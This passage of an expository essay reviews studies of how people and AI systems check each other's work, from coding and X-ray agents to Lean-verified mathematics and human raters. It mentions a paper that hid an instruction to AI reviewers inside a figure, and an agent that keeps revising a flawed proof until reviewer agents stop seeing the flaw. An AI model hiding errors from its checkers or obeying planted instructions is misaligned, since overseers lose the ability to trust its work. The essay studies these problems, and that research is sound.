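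These were hard cases, because an agent had already submitted every wrong piece as finished. A reviewer might do much better on the careless errors that an agent or a supplied test would normally catch. The reviewers also had to judge each piece as a whole, whereas an AI reviewer in a company can point to a suspicious line and leave the decision to a person. So the result doesn't measure how well the AI reviews at He's company worked, but it is a strong reason not to treat an AI's approval as a replacement for the human reviews that disappeared.

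### One message from outside

The agents were better at repairing mistakes than at finding them. In another version of the experiment, whenever the agent failed a request, Cuadron and Gupta told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to fix the code. The average share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%, and individual models gained between 1 and 22 percentage points. Giving the agent a fresh start on the same code without telling it about the failure didn't help.

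Because the agent didn't know what was wrong, its repairs sometimes broke code that had worked, and the share of chains in which this happened rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. In experiments on two models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of "verification failed". A user who can say "the total ignores refunds" is therefore better off saying so than asking the agent to try again.

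In the experiment, the message came from hidden tests that caught every failure they covered. Real users don't have these tests and can report only what they notice. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* recognised the defect in about 30 of 71 cases, so real users would probably recover less of the loss than the agents did here.

However, a user doesn't have to be certain before she objects. Cuadron and Gupta also rejected some correct work at random, and in about 98% of those cases the code still worked after the agent's unnecessary repair. Rejecting one correct piece in ten reduced the share of completed chains by at most two percentage points, although rejecting half of them removed most of the benefit. Wrongly doubting an agent's code usually wastes only the time the agent takes to look again, so it is less risky than wrongly doubting an AI's diagnosis, which may lead a doctor to give a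 patient the wrong treatment. A programmer should raise her doubts before she gives the agent its next request, because the agent will build on the existing code.

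## Research teams: an X-ray experiment and computer-checked mathematics

Nobody can write hidden tests for a research question whose answer is unknown, so research teams have to find their errors in other ways. They can ask whether a result makes physical sense or show it to an expert, and in mathematics they can have a computer check every step of a proof.

### One scientist and five agents

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of agents for more than 50 hours in all. The team studied films of crystals small enough to pack together in regular patterns. An X-ray beam passes through one spot on the film, and the scattered rays show how the crystals are arranged there. For example, rod-shaped crystals produce a pattern with six-fold symmetry when they stand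 on end and two-fold symmetry when they lie flat. The team chose each new spot based on the results so far.

A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four specialist agents. The operator agent moved the sample and took the measurements. The analysis agent interpreted the scattering patterns, and the steering agent used a statistical model to choose the next spot to measure. The writer agent drew live maps of the results. All five ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They wrote code to run established scientific programs, which did the physics calculations. The scientist set the goals, changed them as results came in and inspected the maps.

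An experiment like this typically needs three experts, and a basic version used to take about six hours to set up. The scientist and the agents took between 100 and 133 minutes. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the team's text but made about a third of its decisions.

### Tracing an error from its source to its fix

In the third experiment, the team had configured the steering agent's program to allow spots as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. But the scientist saw on the writer agent's map that the measured spots still lay on a grid with 0.05 mm spacing. The steering agent then corrected its program. Rereading the setting would not have revealed the mistake, because the setting was correct but had no effect.

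Luthra and colleagues reconstructed chains like this one for 392 corrections in the team's saved messages. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the messages in two separate passes and listed the points where a participant showed an earlier claim or action to be wrong. A correction found in only one pass stayed on the list if at least two of three further checks confirmed it. The model then linked each correction to the original mistake, the message where a participant first caught it and the message reporting the fix. Each link also had to hold up in two of three checks.

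Adding up the paper's counts for the three experiments gives this picture:

| Who introduced the error | Errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by a specialist agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | 14 | 5 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 26 | 66 | 53 |
| No message found | 36 | 2 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 392 | 57 | 176 | 159 |

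Depending on the experiment, 59% to 68% of the corrections involved two or more participants in introducing, catching or fixing the error. One participant did all three in only 7% to 13% of the corrections. Many of the errors were small. In 146 cases (37%), only a mistaken statement, such as a misread result, needed fixing.

The scientist caught 53 (16%) of the 335 errors that the audit traced to agents, and the agents caught the rest, including many of their own. These counts give a typing error the same weight as a fault that spoils an hour of measurements, so they don't show how important the scientist's catches were.

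Several of them were hard to make from code alone. The scientist noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the standing rods when the goal was to map the ones lying flat, and the agents then found a bias in how the program chose spots. The scientist also spotted crystal orientations calculated from patterns with no real peak. The agents were good at reading code and logs to find out why something had gone wrong, while the scientist more often noticed that a result looked physically wrong.

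The agents also caught easy mistakes by the scientist, who once gave them the wrong data folder and another time a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. According to the audit, the scientist made only one fix in the whole record, to the program connecting the agents to the instrument.

### What three experiments can support

The audit is good evidence of how this team corrected errors, but weaker evidence of how well it did so. Like the logs of developers' sessions with coding agents, it leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so it can't show what share of errors the team caught. If the team missed ten errors, its record was excellent, but if it missed 400, it caught less than half.

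The share of corrections involving two or more participants also doesn't show that teamwork improved the checking. A team that divides its work among six participants will naturally have many errors that one participant introduces and another finds. Luthra and colleagues didn't run the same experiment with one agent, or without the scientist, so they have no baseline for the 59% to 68%.

The differences between the experiments are best treated as ideas for later tests. The specialists caught 59% of the lead agent's errors in the second experiment, compared with 30% in the first and 25% in the third. In the second experiment, the lead agent could hold only a fifth as much text in view, and the software had to condense its record of the work 21 times instead of once or twice. Luthra and colleagues suggest that this may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the goals and the programs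 also changed between experiments.

The labels seem reasonably sound. A human annotator confirmed 18 of the 21 correction chains in a sample, and two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of all 392. Counting only the chains that both models confirmed barely changes the share involving several participants. But the results come from one scientist at one instrument, and Luthra and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other teams.

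### Six days without a scientist

The X-ray agents had someone who could tell them when a result looked wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 but did a research project largely by themselves.

They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other was how to detect that the data reaching a model no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to powerful computers, and it could hand tasks to helper agents. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

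The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

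In the second project, the agent tried and discarded six approaches within the first 14 hours. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. The human reviewer called this a huge leap, because the failure of a few methods doesn't show that every method fails. The agent still had about 110 hours left when it gave up on its last approach, and it finished with 59% of its model budget unspent.

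An AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection. The agents sent their drafts to a reviewing agent that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance, even after revisions. It pointed out many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The checking worked better than the agents' response, which was to add caveats and narrow their claims instead of starting again.

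Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence that agents are poor at reviewing their own code. A fair test would also include good papers.

Another weakness of AI reviewers is that an author can try to manipulate them. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a published paper with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

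Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail at research. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them less open to a different approach. Some of the researchers who designed the test disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. But a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ended in much the same way, though newer models might do better.

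The test also doesn't show how much human help the agents needed. The X-ray scientist asked for 23 changes while the experiments were running, and the team typically made the first measurement under a new plan 22 minutes after the request. But nobody told the research agents to abandon a failing idea when they still had four days left. Such a message might have saved a project, or the agent might merely have added another caveat. Kirgis and colleagues could test this by letting the original authors send one comment on the second day.

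### A mathematician and a team of agents

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that involves a person much earlier. A mathematician first discusses the problem with a coordinating agent and approves a list of goals. Other agents then search the literature, write code and attempt proofs, while the mathematician can read their drafts and redirect their work. Reviewer agents examine each report, and the system can mark it as finished only when all of them approve. Otherwise, the mathematician sees a warning that the report may contain unresolved problems.

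The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open question about groups, which are structures that describe symmetry. Mathematicians can specify a group by listing rules that its elements obey. The question was whether every finite group has such a list where removing any one rule would make the group infinite.

The agents tried to prove this and to disprove it. While reviewing the attempted disproof, a reviewer agent noticed a method that might prove it instead. Another agent wrote up that method, and a reviewer agent found a flaw in the write-up. Lackenby read the rejected proof, thought its strategy was very clever and realised he knew how to fill the gap. The system wrote out the completed proof. Lackenby then generalised the result and asked for a final review, which found two minor problems that he fixed.

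The reviewer agents contributed an important idea and caught an error, but the answer depended on a person reading a proof that the system had marked as wrong. Someone who looked only at approved reports would have missed that proof. Lackenby said the system works best for people who know the area, which makes sense, because he had to recognise a good idea inside a failed argument.

The agents can also find that a question needs changing. Another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, gave the system a conjecture about a sequence of numbers. Calculations showed that it failed in the first two cases but seemed to hold afterwards, so the agents amended it and claimed a proof of the new version. People were still checking the proof when Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper.

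The system's developers chose these success stories for publication, and they report that other mathematicians found the system less useful. They also describe a worrying failure in which an agent sometimes keeps revising a flawed proof until the reviewer agents can no longer see the flaw, although it is still there. The review process then hides an error that was originally easy to find. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare, but the resulting arguments can be difficult for people to untangle too.

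Part of the difficulty is that the system's proofs are informal. Like most published mathematics, they leave routine steps for the reader to fill in, so a reviewer can accept a step because it sounds right.

### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Lean is a widely used one.

To prove on paper that the sum of two even numbers is always even, a mathematician might just write the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and note that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*). In Lean, she first has to state the claim in a formal language, using a definition of "even" such as "twice some whole number". Her proof must then identify *m* + *n* as the whole number whose double is the sum, and show that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*) using rules of arithmetic that Lean already has.

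A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step. If she writes only that the result is obvious, or forgets a case, the kernel won't accept the proof. Other parts of the software can fill in routine steps for her, but the kernel checks those as well.

This makes Lean very useful for checking an AI's work. Confident wording doesn't affect the kernel's check, and a formal proof, like the route through Fok and Weld's maze, is valid however the model found it.

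A reader should still check for two loopholes. An author can mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry", which makes Lean treat the step as proved. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and in the worst case that axiom could be the theorem itself. Both are easy to find, because Lean can list every unproved assumption a theorem depends on.

### When 3 minus 5 is 0

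It is harder to tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If it doesn't, a proof that Lean accepts can still leave the original question unanswered.

In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another must give a natural number. No natural number equals 3 − 5, so Lean defines the result as 0. The rule is convenient for programmers, and experienced users know about it, but it can change what a statement means.

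Suppose someone asks an AI to prove that a shop's income minus its costs is never below zero. This is false, because a shop with an income of 3 and costs of 5 has lost 2. But if the AI declares income and costs to be natural numbers, Lean will accept a one-line proof, because subtracting natural numbers in Lean always gives a natural number, which can't be below zero. The proof is valid and the formal statement looks almost identical to the request, but the conclusion about the shop is wrong.

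The same rule can also make a true claim false. In ordinary arithmetic, if *a* − *b* = 0, then *a* and *b* are equal. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 = 0, even though 3 and 5 are not equal. This version of the problem is less dangerous than the shop's false profit, which gives no warning. Here the AI will fail to prove the claim, and somebody will probably ask why.

The remedy is to use integers, which include negative numbers, and to convert to them before subtracting. If the AI converts only the result, 3 − 5 has already become 0.

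A person who checks a formal statement has to read the statement and every unfamiliar definition it uses, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. They can also try cases with known answers, as a programmer would test the billing code with a refund equal to the charge. Using Lean to calculate income minus costs for an income of 3 and costs of 5 would expose the problem.

It also helps if the person who checks the statement doesn't rely on the AI's account of it, which may contain the same misunderstanding. Bérczi's agents had a good reason to amend his conjecture, but a mathematician needs to know about any such change before treating a proof as an answer to the original question.

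### OpenAI's ten results in August

OpenAI's 2026 releases show how much of the checking Lean can take over and how much remains. In February, the company posted attempts at ten research-level problems, written as informal proofs. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

In August, the company published ten more results, this time all with Lean proofs. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. This division of work is sensible as long as someone independent checks the formal statements against the original problems, because the model could misunderstand a problem and carry the mistake into its translation.

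According to Scientific American, experts who read the results closely also complained that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Lean can't detect this, because a proof copied from another paper passes just as easily as a new one.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used an average of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro. The exceptions include a Riemann zeta function result whose write-up a person edited for readability.

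Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a formal proof and 216 do not.

For the formalized results, a mathematician can concentrate on checking the statement, the definitions and any added axioms. If those are right, the theorem is true, though the written argument could still contain a mistake because Lean checks only the formal proof. Someone has to check the arguments for the unformalized results line by line, and OpenAI said that some of those results could contain errors.

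According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on a construction from the same work. The company also revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements or clarify their conditions. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he suspected there would be more errors.

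Lean reliably catches mistakes like a plus sign where there should be a minus, provided they are in the proof. If such a mistake is in the formal statement, Lean may accept a proof of the wrong theorem. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised make up about 2% of the release. That figure counts only what people found and OpenAI acted on in the first day, so it isn't an error rate.

Formalizing the rest would help, and it needn't take long. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to find an earlier result, a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, and 17 hours to formalize and verify it. But some areas of mathematics still lack the formal definitions and basic theorems that a Lean proof would build on. Writing new definitions also gives a person more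 to check, since each one could behave unexpectedly, as the subtraction rule does.

### What mathematicians made of them

OpenAI consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release the manuscripts. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed the findings, and mathematicians had not yet confirmed the most famous claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science.

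Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power and the number of problems attempted, but not the prompts. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much of the reasoning came from the model and how much from the people instructing it, since a prompt can suggest the right method.

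Zheng and colleagues point out that an AI can write a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to verify it. At three working days per manuscript, one expert would need about ten years to verify all 722. Mathematicians will have to choose which ones to read, and a false result in an obscure area could go unnoticed for a long time.

Some of the manuscripts are also hard to read. 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* retells an article by Melissa Lee in The Conversation. A senior colleague of hers tried to read a manuscript about a problem that had long interested him, and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it immediately as a journal reviewer. This is one reader's opinion of one manuscript, and it concerns the writing rather than the truth of the result. But mathematicians use proofs to learn why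 something is true, and they can't learn much from a proof they can't follow, even if Lean accepts it.

As an easier check, Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, and it dismissed the result as a serious hallucination. That is weak evidence that the result is false. A model may reject a proof simply because the problem is famous and has been open for decades, and a reviewer that doubts every claimed solution to such a problem will be right about most of them without finding any mistakes. To be useful, the model would need to identify the line where the proof fails, so that a mathematician could check it.

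## Raters of AI output: when a team beats its better member

AI developers routinely pay people to judge what their models write. These raters mark false statements, pick the better of two replies or decide whether an AI behaved suspiciously. Developers use these judgments to train and test models, so if raters approve a mistake, training can teach the next model to repeat it. Many models now score higher than the raters who judge them, so it's reasonable to ask whether a person and an AI together judge any better than the AI alone.

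### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each included results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many experiments tested several versions of a task, so the collection gave 370 comparisons.

On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever partner was better (Hedges' g = −0.23, confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would beat about 41% of the better partner's scores, where 50% would be a tie. The teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. So the AI usually helped people, but if only accuracy mattered, using the stronger partner alone would have been better on average.

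The average hides large differences between experiments:

| Type of experiment | Team compared with the better partner (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|
| People chose between set options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| The AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People alone were better than the AI alone | +0.46 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them, but the difference between creative tasks and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes many routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

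Two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AIs show most clearly how team results differ depending on whether the person or the AI is the stronger partner. In one, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they were right 69% of the time. In the other, people identifying birds scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they scored 90%.

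Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. This explanation fits the bird example, but the pattern also arises partly because matching the better member gets harder as the AI becomes more accurate. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference across the collected studies.

### What has changed as models improved

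If teams do worse when the AI is the stronger partner, better models should make it harder for a team to beat its AI. In most of the more recent studies, the AI is already the stronger partner. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions from nine sources. On one set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time and the people 81.7%. The researchers excluded that set from their teamwork tests because it had almost no AI errors for people to correct. On the other eight, the AI was still 19 percentage points ahead.

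*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* describes the same difficulty. Its researchers considered more than 40 existing tests of AI systems and rejected many because a model already scored almost perfectly, including one on finding hidden backdoors in code, where a model scored 95.8%. Current research on combining people and AI therefore focuses largely on tasks where the AI still often fails. This is sensible because a person might help with those tasks, but it means the results overstate how much people can add to an AI's judgement in general.

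These studies may understate what experts can add. Most of the raters had no special knowledge of the subject, and Xu and colleagues note that a specialist might contribute much more on the postgraduate science questions in their collection.

### Opportunity, risk and the ceiling

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues measured how much people and AI could gain from a perfect combination. In July and August 2026, 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. For each item, three raters answered alone, three had one kind of AI help, and three had another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the human answer.

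Without help, the raters were right on 62.5% of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Raters wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

On 12.7% of the items, the raters were right and the AI was wrong. The researchers call this share the opportunity, because switching to the human answer would fix an error. They call the 15.5% the risk, because switching on those items would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would get 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% right. This ceiling corresponds to the 88 files in the invented doctor example.

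In symbols, let *A* be the AI's accuracy, *H* the raters' accuracy, Ω the opportunity and *R* the risk. Then:

ceiling = *A* + Ω = *H* + *R*

gain over the better partner = min(Ω, *R*)

A perfect chooser improves on the AI by Ω and on the raters by *R*, so its gain over the better partner is the smaller of the two. Here the AI is better, so a team can add at most 12.7 points. A real method for choosing between the answers improves on the AI only if it switches to the raters' answer on more opportunity items than risk items.

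If the raters' mistakes were independent of the AI's, the opportunity would be 0.625 × 34.7% = 21.7%, and the ceiling 87%. In fact, the raters were right on only 36.7% of the AI's errors. Some of the 22% of items that both got wrong may have a wrong answer key. The researchers required the keys to be at least 90% accurate, so up to 10% of them could be wrong.

### Two kinds of help

Help from an AI can make a rater less useful as a check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warned that raters might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-fed" them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved. Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help meant to leave raters more to do.

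For one group, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each, so that they couldn't simply pick the one with the highest confidence.

For the other group, Gemini 3 Flash divided each item into smaller questions. It answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest blank, and raters could change its answers. Then it either divided the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final answer for the rater to review.

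| | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | Change in accuracy where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Delegated subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

(Each row counts the errors of the model that gave the help, so the two catch rates for unaided raters differ slightly.)

Overall accuracy barely moved because two large changes nearly cancelled out. With candidate answers, raters' accuracy fell 16.1 points on the 34.7% of items Sonnet got wrong, which lowered the total by 5.6 points. It rose 7.3 points on the 65.3% Sonnet got right, which added 4.8. Raters with candidate answers corrected only 20.6% of Sonnet's errors, over 40% fewer than raters without them. Those corrections cover about 7% of all items, so even someone who always chose correctly between the rater's answer and Sonnet's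 would reach only about 72% accuracy.

Some of the lost corrections concerned safety. Unaided raters correctly rejected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans for a household robot. Raters with candidate answers rejected 81.2%, and raters with subtasks rejected 84.9%. Both aided groups were better than unaided raters at approving safe plans.

### How the help went wrong

When Sonnet's favourite of the three candidates was wrong and another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about deception and 16% of the time on questions about which reply a user preferred. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet favoured, so perhaps its reasons for that answer were more persuasive.

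In one example, a user asked which statement about eating disorders fitted "my demographic trend". The assistant answered "statistically less likely", which assumes that the user is male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters called that deceptive. Sonnet's list included both a correct account of the contradiction and an argument for "not deceptive", and two of the three raters who saw the list chose "not deceptive".

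Raters were supposed to take over the uncertain parts, but the subtasks often left them little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

Splitting a question into subtasks can also steer the person who answers it. When three raters compared two replies about music and hormones without help, all of them preferred the one that ended by asking about a movie the user had seen, as had the original user. Gemini's subtasks were to check whether the user's message mentioned a movie (no) and whether the reply therefore contained an irrelevant reference (yes). All three raters who had this help chose the other reply. Each subtask answer looked reasonable, but the screen didn't show the earlier conversation, which may well have mentioned a movie.

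Shi and colleagues picked these examples from items where help made an unusually large difference, so the examples show what can go wrong but not how often.

### Comparisons of conditions, not proven effects

The help may not have caused the fall in the catch rate. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random. All the unaided judgements about the household robot came from just 11 people, while 43 people did the version with subtasks. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could account for some of the difference.

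Most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge came from a flaw in the researchers' software and disappeared when they fixed it. The software had discarded 25.8% of the unaided answers to these questions because raters had typed them in an unexpected format, but almost none of the answers from raters with subtasks, whose screen controlled the format.

The catch rate counts the errors Sonnet and Gemini made when they answered alone, which were not always the errors raters saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters. On one of those sets, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when raters saw candidate answers. Bad advice from the models may explain that drop just as well as poor checking by the raters.

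Still, the overall pattern is hard to explain by weaker raters. A less able group should do worse on everything, but the raters with help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. The pattern could also have arisen if more people in those groups secretly asked a chatbot, which would have moved their answers towards the AI's, and the researchers don't know what raters looked up. But randomised experiments with puzzles have found the same pattern, so the help most likely made raters agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right.

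### Why routing by confidence gained nothing on average

Instead of helping raters, a developer can collect separate answers from the raters and the AI and choose between them. Shi and colleagues tried three rules based on confidence:

- Use the AI's answer unless its confidence falls below a set threshold.
- Use whichever answer has the higher confidence.
- Estimate from both confidence scores how likely each answer is to be right, and use the likelier one.

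They measured the AI's confidence in several ways, such as asking how sure it was or checking how often it gave the same answer in five attempts. For the raters, they could use agreement among the three. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, and pairing of AI and raters. For each, they used the rule that did best on the test items, which biases the results in the method's favor. Even so, the teams scored on average 0.3 points lower than the better partner did alone.

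Some combinations helped. Across all test items, using the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unaided raters, gave 67.9%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. The ceiling was 79.1%, so this rule achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain.

The main problem is that confidence was a poor guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement among raters. A router has to compare two of these unreliable signals.

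Calibrating the scores doesn't solve this. An AI is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. But an AI that is right on 65% of items and reports 65% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, and a router can't use its scores to pick which answers to replace.

The worst cases are errors the AI makes consistently. On 39 items in the unsafe robot tasks, the raters were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time, so the rule kept Sonnet's answer. The researchers also had a language model read each question and predict whether a person or an AI would do better. On average, this method scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On one set of factual questions, it hardly chose between the two, sending 98% to people.

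Giving raters subtasks to help them didn't improve the combined result either. They were more confident than unaided raters, so the router chose their answers more often.

### Why a person added more than a second model

Asking Gemini might be a cheaper way to catch Sonnet's errors than using raters. The two models were about equally accurate, and both beat the raters on the test items, though Gemini did so only narrowly. But the raters had more to add to Sonnet's judgments than Gemini did.

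Shi and colleagues measured how closely two judges' right and wrong answers matched, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same items. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and about 0.41 between each model and the raters. Always choosing the correct answer when either member of a pair had it would give 74.9% accuracy for the two models, 78.1% for Gemini and the raters, and 79.1% for Sonnet and the raters. The raters corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight question sets.

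Sonnet and the raters made different mistakes on some kinds of item. In reports by an AI trader that had received an insider tip, Sonnet wrongly called 31 honest reports deceptive when the raters judged them correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. On robot tasks with clearly specified actions, raters refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that the raters accepted. Among the safe tasks, Sonnet accepted 15 that raters refused, and raters accepted only one that Sonnet refused.

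Shi and colleagues found these patterns by looking back through the results, and similar rules taken from Xu and colleagues' earlier study had already failed to carry over to the new items. So a router that used the patterns, for example by sending every robot task that Sonnet accepts to a person, might not work as well on new tasks.

Each human answer combined the work of three raters, and individuals did noticeably worse. On the cultural questions, single raters were right about 60% of the time and groups of three 71%. The comparison also includes only two models, and a model trained very differently might make more distinctive mistakes. Finally, it compares the highest accuracy each team could reach in theory, and no method came close to that. A second model that adds little in theory may still help more in practice than a person if nobody can tell which of the person's corrections are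 right.

### Fact-checking, where routing worked

An earlier study, *Human-AI Complementarity* by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had better results. In it, people and an AI checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users. The AI searched the web, quoted what it found and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

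The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the raters' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. The researchers used the raters' verdict instead of the AI's on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. The switch added about 30 correct verdicts and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine ways of helping raters with the sentences the AI was unsure about. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters much more accurate when the AI was right but significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so there was no clear gain overall. Showing only search results and quoted evidence worked better. A quotation can be useful to a rater even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Where the AI's verdict was right, the evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3%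 to 79.3%. Where it was wrong, they got 64.0% right with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance. So the evidence helped without lowering the catch rate, which neither kind of help in Shi and colleagues' study did.

Sending the uncertain sentences to raters who had evidence raised the total from 89.3% to 91.3%. Part of that gain may have come from practice, because the study compared new ratings with evidence to older ratings without it, and many of the same people could take part in both. In a later round, unaided raters had improved so much that routing sentences to them reached 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. Developers therefore have to keep testing whether a form of help still works as raters gain experience.

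### Why the results differ

Xu and colleagues tried to repeat the success on a wider range of questions, including long documents, difficult science and signs of deception. Routing barely helped:

| | AI alone | Raters alone | Routed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking (Jain) | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |
| Mixed questions (Xu) | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% |
| Safety-related items (Shi, with Sonnet) | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% |

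The 0.4-point gain on the mixed questions amounts to about four of the 952 test items. The researchers estimate that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't show whether routing helped.

Fact-checking was different because the raters beat the AI by almost 11 points on the items the AI was unsure about. By contrast, on the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and the raters' majority answer 35.2%. Those items were hard for everyone, so handing them to the raters gained little. On questions about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Routing therefore requires confidence scores that identify the AI's likely errors, and people who can do better than the AI on those items. Using an AI risk score to allocate mammogram readings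 depends on the same two conditions.

Some of the difference also comes from how the thresholds were chosen. Jain and colleagues picked their 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they reported the result, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI. The two later studies set their thresholds on separate items, which is a stricter test.

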